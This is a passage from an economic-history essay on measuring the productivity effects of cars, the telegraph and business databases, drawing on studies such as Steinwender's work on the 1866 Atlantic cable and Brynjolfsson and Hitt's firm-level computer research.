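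Between 1910 and 1914 the average car became 11% more expensive, but it also became much larger and more powerful, and the price of a comparable car fell by 26%. Quality-adjusted prices fell fastest before 1918, by 11 to 14% a year, about half the rate for personal computers in the 1980s. An index that began in 1920 would leave out most of the fall.

The method probably understates the gain, because Raff and Trajtenberg had no sales figures and so counted every model equally. Ford's Model T was a tiny fraction of the models on offer but a large share of the cars sold. In some years it cost as much as 40% less than its size, power and other features would suggest. A separate price index for Ford was less than half the general one in 1922–24, although the two were close again by 1930.

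A hedonic index also has a more basic limitation. It compares the prices of characteristics, so it cannot measure what a cheap, simple car was worth to someone who previously could not afford any car. In 1906 annual national output per person was $336, and every new car cost more than that. By 1940 output per person was $754, and 59 models sold for that much or less. The gain to these new owners was consumer surplus, and estimating it would require data on how many of each model people bought.

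The Bureau of Labor Statistics' price index for cars was weighted by sales but not corrected for quality, yet it moved broadly in line with Raff and Trajtenberg's quality-corrected index between 1914 and 1930. An uncorrected index is therefore not always badly wrong. But the quality-corrected price had already fallen by 61% by 1914, when the comparison starts.

### The car's share of economic growth

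The economist Robert Gordon has argued that the rapid progress of the mid-twentieth century came from a few "great inventions", which he groups into electricity, the internal combustion engine, chemicals, and entertainment and communications. Bakker, Crafts and Woltjer (2017) tested this idea in *The Sources of Growth in a Technologically Progressive Economy*, using growth accounts for 38 industries from 1899 to 1941. They calculated each industry's contribution to national growth in total factor productivity (TFP) by multiplying its TFP growth by its share of value added.

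Transport equipment, the industry that made cars, was among the three with the fastest TFP growth. But the largest contributions came from wholesale and retail trade, railways and farming. Trade ranked only 24th in TFP growth but produced about 14% of value added, so even a modest improvement there made a large contribution.

The estimated contribution of the great inventions depends heavily on whether trade is counted among them. The four groups account for about 38% of TFP growth with trade included, or 0.49 percentage points of the 1.3% a year that Bakker and colleagues found, and 21% without it. Shops and warehouses benefited from trucks, but they also grew larger and changed how they worked, and industry accounts cannot separate the effect of trucks from the effect of these other changes.

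ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, cites an estimate that electricity and the combustion engine alone accounted for 30% of American productivity growth in 1899–1941. It thinks this is probably too low, because the economists could measure the effect in only some industries. Bakker and colleagues looked for productivity gains that had spread from the great inventions to other industries. Among manufacturers in the 1930s, TFP growth picked up more where firms had added more equipment embodying these inventions. Including this effect raises the great inventions' share in that period from 45% to 56%. However, the relationship disappeared when they included industries outside manufacturing, where many of the trucks were.

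These accounts are also limited to private business. GDP includes the price of a family's new car, but no productivity series includes the hours the family saves by driving it. According to the land-use theory behind Baum-Snow's study, people use faster travel partly to live on more land farther from the centre. Part of the benefit would then appear in the spread of suburbs and in what people pay for larger homes.

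## The telegraph: cotton prices and railway track that was never laid

The electric telegraph is older than the car and the factory motor, and it left far fewer physical traces than either. An operator sent a message by breaking an electric current in patterns that stood for letters, and an operator at the other end wrote the letters down. Samuel Morse opened a line between Washington and Baltimore in 1844 with $30,000 from Congress. By 1866 Western Union had absorbed its last two big competitors and, according to the economist Tomas Nonnenmacher, held over 90% of the American market.

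Economic historians have looked for the telegraph's effect mainly in market prices and railway records. Prices in distant markets show how quickly merchants learned news from one another's markets and acted on it. Railway records show how much traffic a company could run on a single line of track.

### Poles, wires and messages

| United States | 1870 | 1880 | 1890 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miles of pole line | 72,000 | 111,000 | 225,000 | 236,000 |
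| Miles of wire | 150,000 | 291,000 | 849,000 | 1,166,000 |
| Telegraph capital before depreciation ($ million) | 12.7 | 22.6 | 62.6 | 86.4 |
| Western Union messages (million) | 9.2 | 29.2 | 55.9 | 63.2 |

The first three rows come from Gallman and Rhode (2020), in *Communication and Electric Utilities*, and the message figures are from Nonnenmacher. Gallman and Rhode could not use the telegraph companies' accounts. In the 1860s, for example, Western Union gave its shareholders a 100% stock dividend and balanced its books by doubling the stated value of its "franchise and equipment".

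They worked from physical counts instead. In 1866 the postmaster general had estimated that a line with one wire would cost $150 a mile to build, a line with three wires $300 and a line with six $580. A simple formula fits these figures closely:

cost of lines = K × (miles of poles + 1.3 × miles of wire)

K is a dollar amount that depends on construction quality. Gallman and Rhode set it at $37 for 1890, in 1860 prices, which gives 37 × (225,000 + 1.3 × 849,000), or about $49 million. Adding office equipment and converting to 1890 prices brings the total to $62.6 million. Telegraph lines lasted only about ten years, and after depreciation the stock was worth roughly $36 million.

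These numbers are approximate, and the 1890 mileage is itself an estimate scaled up from Western Union's figures. But for 1880, when the census made a separate valuation, the two totals are $22.6 million and $18.7 million, so the order of magnitude is probably right. American national output in 1890 was about $12 billion, so all the country's telegraph poles, wires and instruments, priced as new, were worth about half of one percent of a year's output.

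The visible part of the telegraph network grew more slowly than its capacity. In the 1890s, companies added 37% more wire but only 5% more miles of poles, because they mostly hung new wires on existing lines. From 1874 they could also use Thomas Edison's quadruplex system, which sent two messages in each direction along one wire at once. Some of the physical trace was also temporary. *Infrastructure, Pole Yards, and Hidden Labor within the Telegraph System, 1880s–1930s* notes that companies could put up and abandon branch lines quickly.

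Spending on telegrams was small too. Western Union's average charge fell from $1.09 a message in 1867 to 30 cents at the end of the century. The economic historian Alexander Field calculates in *Communications* that the general fall in prices would account for about half of this drop. At 30 cents each, the 63 million messages of 1900 brought in about $19 million, or roughly 0.1% of national output. Western Union carried fewer than one telegram per American in 1890, and most of its customers were businesses. If the telegraph had a large economic effect, it came from how these businesses used the news they received.

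### Cotton news before and after the Atlantic cable

In the 1860s merchants bought cotton at the New York exchange, shipped it to Liverpool and sold it there to mill owners. A merchant had to decide how much to send without knowing what it would fetch on arrival. News of Liverpool prices came by steamship, which took 7 to 15 days. On 28 July 1866 a telegraph cable under the Atlantic began working, and the delay fell to about one day.

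Steinwender (2018), in *Real Effects of Information Frictions*, treated the 1866 cable as a natural experiment because merchants could not have planned around its completion date. The backers had been trying to lay a cable for almost ten years, but one had failed after three weeks in 1858 and another had broken in 1865. Few people expected the 1866 attempt to succeed, and the weather determined how fast the ship could lay the cable.

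She collected daily figures from the *New York Times* and the *Liverpool Mercury* for the year before the cable and the year after it, 604 working days in all. The prices in both cities were for the same grade of cotton, "middling American". The New York paper also reported shipments to Liverpool and what they cost. Both papers printed the latest prices from across the ocean along with the date of the news, so Steinwender could tell what a New York merchant could have known about Liverpool on any given day, which researchers can rarely observe.

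| Cotton, New York and Liverpool | Year before cable | Year after cable | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the latest news (working days) | 10.0 | 1.3 | −87% |
| Liverpool price minus New York price (pence per pound) | 2.56 | 1.65 | −35% |
| Variance of that price gap | 3.36 | 0.25 | −93% |
| Average daily exports (bales) | 460 | 632 | +37% |
| Variance of daily exports (thousand bales, squared) | 0.29 | 0.62 | +114% |

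Some gap between the two prices is normal, because shipping cotton costs money. But the gap became smaller and much steadier, while exports became larger and less steady. When merchants learned within a day that demand in Liverpool was strong, they shipped more at once, and when it was weak they held back, so prices in the two cities had less time to drift apart. Average exports could rise because better news let merchants ship more in a boom but could not reduce their shipments in a slump if they were already shipping none.

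In the autumn of 1865, slow news delayed New York's response to a rise in the Liverpool cotton price. On 30 September demand from the mills picked up, and the Liverpool price rose by 12% in two days. The next steamship reached New York on 2 October with prices from 23 September, a week before the rise. New York learned of the rise only on 9 October, and its own price and exports then jumped.

Two years of data from one trade could also mislead because the Civil War had ended only three months before the first year began, and American cotton harvests were still around half their pre-war size. Steinwender found nearly the same fall in the average price gap after subtracting transport costs, controlling for the amount of cotton reaching New York, and excluding four weeks when nobody exported because the threat of war between Austria and Prussia had depressed the Liverpool price. Merchants did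 not start trading cotton futures across the Atlantic until about 1868, too late to explain the change.

She also used smaller, accidental differences in how long news took to arrive. Before the cable, wind and weather made some steamships faster than others, and afterward the line occasionally broke for a few days. Over the whole period, each extra day's delay in the news was associated with about a 23% higher variance in the price gap. The evidence is weaker when she looks only at variation within each year. The estimate then falls to 15%, with a standard error of 9 points.

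A more convincing check compares which Liverpool prices New York followed before and after the cable. In the year before, New York prices followed the Liverpool prices brought by steamship, but not the previous day's Liverpool price, which nobody in New York could yet know. In the year after, they followed the telegraphed price, and the ten-day-old price that a ship would have carried no longer mattered. It is hard to see why a general recovery from the war would have caused this switch, though it could have narrowed the price gap. The test is less clear for exports. They responded to Liverpool news before the cable, but the estimates for the year after are too imprecise to confirm that they still did.

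### Why small price gaps cost little and large ones a lot

Steinwender then estimated what slow news had cost. Suppose merchants send too little cotton, so that the Liverpool price on arrival exceeds the New York price plus transport. The first missing bale would have brought a gain equal to the whole price gap, because a mill valued it at that much more than it cost to supply. Each further bale would have narrowed the gap, by lowering the price in Liverpool and raising it in New York, so the last missing bale would have brought almost no gain. The total loss is therefore half the price gap multiplied by the number of missing bales. But the number of missing bales is itself proportional to the gap, so the loss rises with its square:

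loss = (P_L − P_N − t)² ÷ 2(b_D + b_S)

P_L is the price in Liverpool when the cargo arrives, P_N is the price in New York when the merchant bought it, and t is the transport cost. The slope b_D is how far an extra thousand bales lowers the Liverpool price, and b_S is how far it raises the New York price. Sending too much cotton causes a loss just as sending too little does, and squaring the gap counts both.

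Steinwender estimates that an extra thousand bales a day narrowed the gap by about 1.9 pence a pound, so a gap of 1.9 pence meant merchants had sent 1,000 bales too few. A bale weighed about 400 pounds and the average loss was 0.95 pence a pound, so the day's loss was roughly £1,600. Doubling the gap to 3.8 pence quadrupled the loss to about £6,300, because merchants had sent 2,000 bales too few and lost an average of 1.9 pence a pound.

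The loss is proportional to the square of the gap, so the gap's variance matters as well as its average. If the gap is 2 pence on two successive days, the squares add up to 8. If it is zero on one day and 4 pence on the next, the average is the same, but the squares add up to 16 and the loss is twice as large.

Estimating the slopes was the difficult part, because demand raises prices and shipments together. For the Liverpool slope, Steinwender used the amount of cotton arriving, which could not be a response to that day's demand because the cotton had left New York many days earlier. For the New York slope, she used news from Liverpool, which changed merchants' purchases without directly affecting how much cotton American farmers had to sell.

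By this estimate, the annual loss fell from £838,000 before the cable to £109,000 after it. The difference is about 8% of the value of the cotton exported (95% confidence interval 4% to 13%), or 7% if she leaves out the autumn 1865 episode. About three quarters of the gain came from the lower variance, as merchants moved shipments from weeks when Liverpool needed less cotton to weeks when it needed more. The rest came from the smaller average gap and the larger trade that went with it. Most of the benefit would not appear in annual export totals, because they do not show which week the cotton sailed.

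Steinwender calls the estimate a lower bound. One reason is that it includes no gain from holding smaller stocks, because Liverpool's stocks rose in the first year after the cable. But excluding the war, stocks were about half as large in relative terms in the five years after the cable as in the five years before it. Merchants apparently learned over time that they could store less cotton.

The gain was still small relative to the whole economy. If the other cotton ports gained as much as New York and no other trade gained anything, the total gain was about 3% of American exports. Exports were less than a tenth of national output, so the gain was under 0.3% of output. But cotton was only one of many goods whose sellers used the telegraph.

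### Wheat across the Atlantic and grain in India

Ejrnæs and Persson (2006), in *The Gains from Improved Market Efficiency*, studied weekly wheat prices in Chicago and Liverpool. Under the law of one price, a good should cost the same in two places, apart from transport and other trading costs. When a shock pushed prices away from this relationship, half of the deviation disappeared in 4.2 weeks in 1857–62 and in 1.7 weeks in 1883–89.

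That agrees with the cotton result, but it is weaker evidence that the telegraph was responsible. American grain exports almost stopped during the Civil War and did not recover properly until the 1870s, so the periods in this version of the study are 21 years apart. Steinwender puts the gap in the wheat price data at 15 years. Much else changed in between, including the growth of a specialized commercial press. Ejrnæs and Persson themselves think the big change in information came in the mid-1870s, when newspapers began printing telegraphed news every day. In the version they published in 2010, they conclude that more efficient markets probably increased trade more than cheaper Atlantic transport did.

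Cotton and wheat crossed the ocean on ships that already ran regularly. But in India in the 1860s, grain often moved by pack animal over roads that the rains made almost unusable, so a trader who learned of a high price elsewhere might have had no cheap way to send grain there. *Information and Price Convergence* (Andrabi, Bharat and Kuehlwein, 2021) compared rice prices in 192 districts and wheat prices in 158 between 1862 and 1920. It measured the percentage difference in price between every pair of districts and tested whether the difference shrank when the government telegraph connected them.

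In a simple comparison, a telegraph link without a railway reduced the price difference by less than 1% for wheat and about 4% for rice. But news also spread by word of mouth to districts near a telegraph office. When Andrabi and colleagues allowed for this by comparing with districts that had neither a telegraph nor a neighbour with one, the reductions were about 7% and 13%. The effect was larger along the Ganges and the Grand Trunk Road, where goods were easier to move. The government had built the network mainly to administer and defend the colony, so the lines are less likely to have simply followed growing trade.

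Over the whole period the price differences fell by more than half. Railways and telegraphs together explain about 15% of the fall for wheat and 28% for rice. These figures exclude the telegraph's effect before 1862, by which time a fifth of the pairs of rice districts were already linked. Even so, most of the convergence must have had other causes, and crediting the telegraph with all of it would overstate its effect several times over.

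### Running trains both ways on one track

Field (1992), in *The Magnetic Telegraph, Price and Quantity Data, and the New Management*, considered the effect of faster price news on growth unclear. He was more confident that firms that used the telegraph to coordinate their operations needed less physical capital.

Railways are his best-known case. Nearly all American lines had a single track, with sidings where one train could wait while another passed. Before the telegraph, a timetable fixed where trains would meet. If an eastbound train reached its siding and the westbound one was late, the eastbound crew usually did not know where the other train was. They could wait, perhaps for hours, or go on and risk a head-on collision.

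The telegraph changed this because messages travelled faster than trains. Station agents reported when each train arrived and left, and a dispatcher who saw that the westbound train was an hour late could move the meeting to a siding further along and telegraph orders to both crews through the stations ahead of them. As RailsWest's *Telegraph Enables More Flexible Train Order Operation* explains, this also let railways schedule more trains safely on the same line. Scientific American's *How Trains are Moved by Telegraphic Signals* dates the first practical use to 1850, on the Erie railway in New York, which then had a single track between Piermont and Elmira. At first, some drivers and conductors refused to go past a station on telegraphed orders.

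The obvious alternative to coordinating trains by telegraph was to lay a second track, so that trains in opposite directions never met. Nonnenmacher quotes an estimate that this would have cost $957 million across the American network in 1893. The figure appears to come from Field's 1992 article, whose sources include reports from the federal railway regulator and an 1885 engineers' manual. Nonnenmacher compares it with Western Union's book capitalization of $123 million in the same year, but the company's books were inflated. Gallman and Rhode's estimate for the whole telegraph industry, $62.6 million in 1890, is a better measure. By these estimates, the second track would have cost about 15 times as much.

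The figures are for different years, but this matters little. If telegraph capital grew steadily during the 1890s, it was about $70 million in 1893, which makes the ratio 14 to 1. A bigger uncertainty is how much track the railways would have laid. Many branch lines carried only a few trains a day and could have kept running by timetable, and others might never have been built. But doubling the track on just a quarter of the network, at the same cost per mile, would still have required about $240 million, more than three times the capital of the telegraph industry.

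The cost per mile could be too low. If the $957 million covers all of the roughly 170,000 miles of American railway then in use, it comes to under $6,000 a mile. That would buy rails, ties and ballast, but probably not much widening of embankments, bridges and tunnels. On the other hand, railways had cheaper options than a second track. They could have spaced trains further apart and accepted the delays, or built a visual telegraph like the one in France, where men with telescopes relayed signals between towers. That system would not have worked at night or in fog, and would have carried far fewer messages.

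A second track would have carried more traffic than a well-dispatched single line, so its full price overstates what the telegraph was worth. But it would not have prevented rear-end collisions, so railways would still have needed some way to keep trains on the same track apart.

Track that was never laid leaves no physical trace, so historians can detect the saving only by comparing traffic with track, or by working out what a railway without telegraphs would have needed. In growth accounting, the saving appears as higher total factor productivity (TFP), as did the savings from on-board computers in trucks a century later.

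Besides track, the telegraph could save capital tied up in inventory. Field's *Modern Business Enterprise as a Capital-Saving Innovation* (1987) argued that the main benefit of large firms with many salaried managers was that they moved goods through faster. A wholesaler that sells $1.2 million of goods a year and restocks four times holds about $300,000 of goods at a time. If it can telegraph for supplies and restock twelve times, it needs only $100,000. Meatpackers are a real example. After the refrigerated railway car arrived in 1874, they slaughtered cattle in Chicago and other western cities and sent the beef east at half the cost of shipping live animals. They needed the telegraph to control the shipments, since meat sent where nobody wanted it would spoil. Part of the gain came from the refrigerated car and the railway, and no one has separated their contributions from the telegraph's.

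### Social saving

The calculation about double track is a version of the social saving method, which the economic historian Robert Fogel made famous in *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964). Fogel tested the common belief that railways had been indispensable to American growth by asking what it would have cost to move the freight of 1890 by the next best means, boats and wagons.

Freight charges for farm products travelling between regions would have been lower by water, at about $49 million compared with the $88 million that railways charged. But water rates left out the costs of longer wagon journeys to ports, reloading, more lost cargo, and the much larger stocks merchants would have needed because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. With these costs added, Fogel found that railways had saved about $73 million, or 0.6% of national output. His main estimate of the saving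 for all farm products, including those that moved within a region, was 2.7% of national output.

Fogel regarded such figures as upper limits, because he assumed that people without railways would have shipped the same goods along the same routes. They would instead have adapted, for example by growing more food near the cities. Critics replied that he had allowed too little for the cost of building and maintaining waterways, and that his calculation left out any effects railways had on the rest of the economy.

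Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg have since developed that second objection. They estimate that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railways, a far larger effect than Fogel found. The estimates differ because Fogel's method assumes that firms everywhere already use labour and materials up to the point where another dollar's worth adds just a dollar of output. Under that assumption, drawing more workers and materials into a factory brings no extra gain, because they were worth as much where they came from.

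Suppose some factories could turn another dollar of inputs into $1.30 of output but had not expanded, perhaps because they could not borrow or because they kept prices high. When a railway gives such a factory access to more customers and it grows, the economy gains 30 cents on every added dollar of inputs, on top of any saving in freight. Hornbeck and Rotemberg found such gaps between the value of inputs and output in census data on manufacturers, and found that factories used more inputs where railways had improved access to markets. Their estimate of the gain from railways depends on the size of these gaps, so if the census missed some of the factories' costs, the estimate is too high.

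The same calculation can be applied to the telegraph. At an interest rate of 6%, the $957 million for double track amounts to about $57 million a year, or just under half of one percent of national output in 1890, before subtracting what the railways' telegraphs cost to run. That is close to Fogel's figure for farm products travelling between regions. The telegraph estimate leaves out the savings from holding smaller stocks and the gains from better price news. Hornbeck and Rotemberg's argument suggests it could also be too small because the telegraph helped firms reach distant customers. But it could be too large because it assumes that railways would have doubled every line, which is unlikely.

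### Heavy use by the stock market

Financial markets were among the telegraph's heaviest users. They had two networks of their own: the stock ticker, a printing telegraph that broadcast prices from the exchange, and private wires on which brokers across the country sent orders to New York. Together these lasted from the 1870s to the late 1960s. By 1910 the New York Stock Exchange handled two thirds of American share trading and 90% of bond trading.

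Field (1998), in *The Telegraphic Transmission of Financial Asset Prices and Orders to Trade*, argued that using the telegraph to trade financial assets was unlikely to have given society a return close to the one from using it to coordinate trains and inventories. The telegraph made each share cheaper to trade, but people responded by trading so much more that exchanges, brokers and speculators used more and more labour and equipment.

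Much of the value of fast financial news comes from having it before others do. In Nonnenmacher's example, Buffalo grain prices lagged New York's by four days in 1846 but moved at the same time once the telegraph connected the cities in 1848. A Buffalo trader who heard the New York price first could make money from those who had not, but this mostly moved money from one trader to another. If many people spend time and money trying to be first, the country can end up poorer.

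However, a market in which shares are easy to sell may persuade more people to invest, and their money may build factories and railways. Nonnenmacher believes that one central market certainly brought benefits, but that they are hard to quantify. The cotton trade is easier to judge, because Steinwender could see that news changed how many bales left New York and when.

Counting messages cannot capture this distinction, because a telegram that kept two trains apart counts the same as one in which a speculator sold shares to another. Counts of AI output have the same weakness.

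## Databases: the productivity paradox and investment that went unrecorded

Firms use databases mostly to track their own operations, whereas merchants used the telegraph to learn what was happening in other cities. Before adopting a database, a car parts wholesaler typically kept a card for every item in stock. A clerk updated the count on the card when goods came in or went out, and every few weeks someone checked the cards against the shelves. With a database, each sale immediately reduces the stored count, and the wholesaler's buyer can see at any time which parts are about to run out.

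The firm needs fewer clerks and filing cabinets, but it may save more on safety stock, the goods it holds in case customers order more than usual before the next delivery. Stock managers commonly calculate it like this:

safety stock = z × σ × √T

Here σ is the standard deviation of weekly sales, T is the number of weeks the stock must last before the firm can correct a shortage, and z depends on the risk of running out that the firm accepts (1.65 for a 5% risk). Suppose weekly sales of a brake pad have a standard deviation of 20, staff count the stock every four weeks, and the supplier delivers in one week. T is then 5, and the firm needs 1.65 × 20 × √5, or about 74 spare pads. If a database keeps the count current, T falls to 1 and the firm needs 33.

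Real firms did not always end up with emptier warehouses. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2000) cites a study by Diewert and Smith of a wholesaler that computerized its stock records and then reorganized its stock handling. The wholesaler's total factor productivity (TFP) grew by more than 9% a quarter. Its stock of each item fell steeply, but it carried proportionately more products, so its total stock hardly changed.

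Economists have rarely been able to study databases separately from other business computing. The national accounts group database programs with word processors, payroll programs and other software, and most studies of firms measured computer hardware, regardless of the programs it ran.

### Solow's remark and the explanations for it

Solow wrote in a 1987 book review that the computer age could be seen everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The book's authors, he wrote, were embarrassed that an apparent technological revolution had come with slower productivity growth. According to Triplett, American output per hour grew by 2.9% a year from 1948 to 1973 but by only 1.1% a year afterwards, and total factor productivity growth fell from 1.9% to 0.2%. Economists came to call the combination of new computers and slower growth the productivity paradox, and some hoped that computers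 would end the slowdown.

One explanation was that firms didn't own many computers. In 1997 computers accounted for about 14% of American spending on equipment but only about 2% of the capital stock, because firms scrapped them so quickly. Computers added roughly 0.2 percentage points a year to growth in the 1980s, and only 0.3 or 0.4 even if we assume they earned unusually high returns.

Another explanation was that statisticians were missing the output. More than 70% of private investment in computers went to trade, finance and other services, where output is hard to measure. A cash machine withdrawal, for example, cost a bank about half as much as one from a human teller, but customers made about twice as many withdrawals to take out the same amount of money, so the bank's costs barely changed. Customers gained convenience, but output figures didn't include it because it was free.

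Triplett guessed that this kind of error was too small to resolve the paradox. To explain the slowdown, the error would have had to grow after 1973, but the growth of services would have increased it gradually, and the slowdown was abrupt. He was also not persuaded by the argument that shops were full of new products. The average grocery store carried 2,200 products in 1948, 9,000 in 1972 and 19,000 in 1994, so the number roughly quadrupled in the first period and only doubled in the second. Productivity growth depends on the rate of improvement, and a larger economy needs more new products each year to keep that rate constant.

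Computers might also have been less useful than their buyers expected. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in 1998 that companies abandoned 42% of their information technology projects before completion, and the US tax authority had lost more than $3 billion on one failed system. Some successful uses may have done little for the country as a whole. Faster information about share prices, for example, mainly changed who made money, as it had in the days of the stock ticker.

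### Waiting for computers to pay off

The most popular explanation was that the productivity gains from computers were delayed. Paul David's comparison with factory electrification suggested that firms would need decades to reorganize around computers before productivity surged.

Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, used long American data series to compare electricity with information technology. They dated the start of each era to the year the technology reached 1% in the median industry, measured as a share of horsepower for electricity and of the capital stock for computers and software.

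| United States | Electricity | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the era | 1894 | 1971 |
| Adoption levelled off | about 1929 | still rising in the early 2000s |
| Fall in price relative to consumer prices | about 10-fold, 1903–2000 | about 10,000-fold, 1960–99 |
| Equivalent fall per year | about 2% | about 21% |

The two measures of adoption are different, so the dates are only roughly comparable, but electricity clearly spread more evenly across industries. Computers and software exceeded 5% of capital in the leading industries by 1975, while others did not adopt them substantially until after 1985. Households bought personal computers about as fast as earlier households had connected to electricity, even though the price of computing was falling much faster than the price of electricity had.

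Jovanovic and Rousseau found this slow adoption puzzling. Buyers may have sensibly waited because they expected a far cheaper machine the next year. The cost of learning to use the machine, which falls much more slowly than its price, may also have held them back. If learning was the main obstacle, it cost more than the computer itself, and the figures for computer spending left out most of the investment.

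Triplett thought the comparison with electricity was misleading. Electric power was at first too expensive to replace working water wheels, so its early uses were new ones, such as factories away from rivers. Computers, by contrast, quickly replaced punched-card sorters and mechanical calculators. He argued that firms would have computerized their most valuable tasks first and less valuable ones later. As a student he had waited to use the university's computer, but by the 1990s he had one on his desk that sat idle until he needed it.

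If he was right, there was no large gain still to come. Productivity growth rose from 1995, which counted against his view, but not everyone was convinced at first. In a draft of January 2003, Jovanovic and Rousseau wrote that the country was to some extent still waiting for computers to appear in the productivity figures. In their 2005 version they wrote that this finally seemed to be happening.

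### The revival of the late 1990s

*What's New About the New Economy?* (Bosworth and Triplett, 2001) reports that information equipment and software rose from 9% of American business investment in 1990 to 22% in 1999. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) used growth accounting to test whether this investment explained the revival in growth.

Economists had to estimate what computers earned, since firms do not record it. They assumed that all types of capital earn the same net return, which was about 4% in 1997. A personal computer also lost about 30% of its value a year to depreciation and another 34% to falling computer prices, so it had to earn 68% of its value in a year to be worth owning. On this basis, computer hardware earned 1.4% of income in 1991–95. Its stock grew by 17% a year, so it added 1.4% × 17, or about 0.24 percentage points, to annual growth.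 This supported the view that Solow's paradox came from unrealistic expectations.

Hardware, software and communication equipment together contributed about half a point a year to growth in the early 1990s and 1.1 points in 1996–99. Growth in output per hour rose from about 1.6% a year to nearly 2.7%. Firms' growing use of these technologies accounted for almost half a point of that increase, and more efficient production of computers and their chips accounted for another quarter of a point. Oliner and Sichel concluded that information technology explained about two-thirds of the increase.

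The second part of that estimate came from prices. If chip makers' prices are falling steeply while their input costs are steady, they must be getting more productive, or they would go out of business. Weak demand could also push prices down, but it would reduce profits too, and Intel's profit margin was higher in 1996–99 than in the first half of the decade.

Other economists using similar methods disagreed about how much hardware alone added to growth in the late 1990s. Estimates ranged from 0.36 percentage points a year, by Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh, to more than 0.8, by Karl Whelan. Whelan assumed that a computer stays as useful as new until its owner scraps it, while Oliner and Sichel, who estimated about 0.6, assumed that it loses some usefulness before then.

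Robert Gordon had a more basic objection. Output per hour usually rises in a boom. After adjusting for this and for changes in how officials measured prices, he first estimated that its underlying growth rate had risen by only 0.3 percentage points. Improvements in making computers accounted for the whole increase, so none of it came from the banks, shops and offices that used them. After officials revised the national accounts, he raised his estimate to 0.5 points, which meant other causes could explain a small part of the increase.

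Growth accounting could not settle this argument because it assumes that computers earn a normal return. To find out whether a firm gained more from installing a database than it paid, researchers had to compare firms.

### Firms that bought computers

An early study by Gary Loveman found no sign that computers raised output in 60 business units in the early 1980s. With more and better data, Brynjolfsson and Hitt reported in 1996 that computers added more to output than they cost in about 350 large firms. But well-run firms may buy more computers, and comparing firms at one moment cannot separate the effect of the computers from that of good management.

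Their next study therefore looked at growth, comparing each firm with itself at an earlier date, much as Damron did with cotton mills. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, followed 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They first calculated each firm's TFP growth without counting its computers, and then estimated:

TFP growth = β × growth of computer capital + error

If computers earn a normal return, β should equal their share of the firm's costs. If that share is 1%, a firm that increases its computer capital by 10% should produce 0.1% more.

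Over one-year periods, firms' productivity gains from computers were close to what a normal return on the investment would produce. Over periods of five to seven years, the gains were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the difference to changes that take firms years to make, such as training staff, redesigning jobs and changing what they sell. Part of the difference may come from errors in firms' records of their computer stock, which tend to hide more of the effect over one year than over seven. The estimated gains may also be too high if firms that were going to expand anyway bought more computers.

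These gains occurred before the national revival. That is possible partly because customers will pay a firm for faster delivery or more choice even when official price indexes ignore these improvements. The benefit then shows up in the firm's sales but not in national output. A firm can also gain by taking sales from its rivals.

AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, which summarizes a 1998 article by Brynjolfsson and Hitt, reports that firms combining computers with decentralized work were about 5% more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers but kept their old ways of working could end up worse off than if they had bought none. In 2002 the two researchers and Timothy Bresnahan reported that computers, reorganized work and new products raised output more together than separately. These studies did not assign practices to firms at random, so the same pattern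 would appear if better managers tended to adopt these practices together.

Enterprise software gives a whole company one shared database for its orders, accounts and stock. It allowed a better test of cause and effect because installing it often takes years, so firms buy it well before they first use it. Sinan Aral, Brynjolfsson and D. J. Wu (2006) used one supplier's records of 623 large American customers. If successful firms bought the software because they had money to spend, their results should already have been better at the time of purchase. For the basic system, the researchers found no link between purchase and performance, but firms performed better once they had begun using it. Firms that benefited then tended to buy more programs for managing suppliers and customers, so for these later purchases causation ran in both directions.

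### Thirty years of barcodes

When a cashier scans a package's barcode, the computer looks up the price in the shop's database and can subtract one from the stock recorded there. A Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, scanned the first product in 1974.

Emek Basker (2012) estimated that scanners raised labour productivity in food stores by about 4.5% in the first few years, and by more in stores that sold more packaged goods. The early gains were small compared with the cost of the equipment. Stores had little reason to buy scanners while few packages carried barcodes, and manufacturers had little reason to print barcodes while few stores could read them.

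Basker and Simcoe, in *How barcode changed retailing*, matched barcode registrations to confidential census records of American firms. By the end of the 1970s, firms with barcodes employed 60% of workers in food and drug manufacturing. Other industries followed when large retailers required barcodes, Kmart in 1983 and Walmart in 1987. Within a year of registering, manufacturers employed about 10% more people than similar firms that had not registered. But total manufacturing employment was fairly stable, so much of this gain probably came from orders that would otherwise have gone to other firms, and a national jobs total would not have shown it.

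Manufacturers also registered more trademarks after adopting barcodes, because shops could keep track of a wider range of goods. Imports grew faster in industries where barcodes spread more. The largest productivity gains came in the 1990s and early 2000s as big retail chains expanded, so the change took about 30 years from the first scan. Unlike the database itself, these chains left a physical trace in their very large shops, though cars, highways and cheap imports also helped produce these shops.

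### An asset in the share price

If firms spent years training people and redesigning work, they were building something of lasting value that their accounts mostly left out. Investors may still have noticed it. Tobin's Q is the ratio of a firm's market value to the cost of replacing its recorded assets. In a market without frictions, an extra dollar of any kind of capital should add about a dollar to the firm's value.

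Brynjolfsson, Hitt and Shinkyu Yang reported in 2002 that each dollar of computers a firm owned was associated with roughly ten dollars of market value. They concluded that firms with more computers also had more intangible capital, since investors would not pay ten dollars for a dollar's worth of hardware alone. Suppose a company buys $1 million of computers and spends $9 million training staff and reorganizing its stockrooms. If the work succeeds, investors value the company at $10 million more. A regression that includes the computers but omits the other spending attributes the whole $10 million to the computers.

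*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) used the same reasoning to estimate unrecorded investment for the whole economy. This reasoning can mislead because investors can be too optimistic, and because well-managed firms may both buy more computers and have higher share prices. A high market value can also reflect how costly it would be for competitors to catch up quickly, which the paper's model allows for.

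### The productivity J-curve

Unrecorded investment makes measured productivity too low while a firm is investing and too high once the investment brings in returns. Suppose a firm produces $100 million of output a year and pays $65 million of that to its workers. For one year, its staff spend 5% of their time cleaning up stock records and learning a new database. Valued at their usual pay, that time would have produced $3.25 million of output. The firm gives up that output to build new routines and skills, which then bring in about $1 million a year for as long as they last.

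| $ million | Year before | Year of reorganization | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 96.75 | 101 |
| New routines and skills, unrecorded | 0 | 3.25 | 0 |
| Output including them | 100 | 100 | 101 |
| Recorded TFP (year before = 100) | 100 | 96.75 | 101 |

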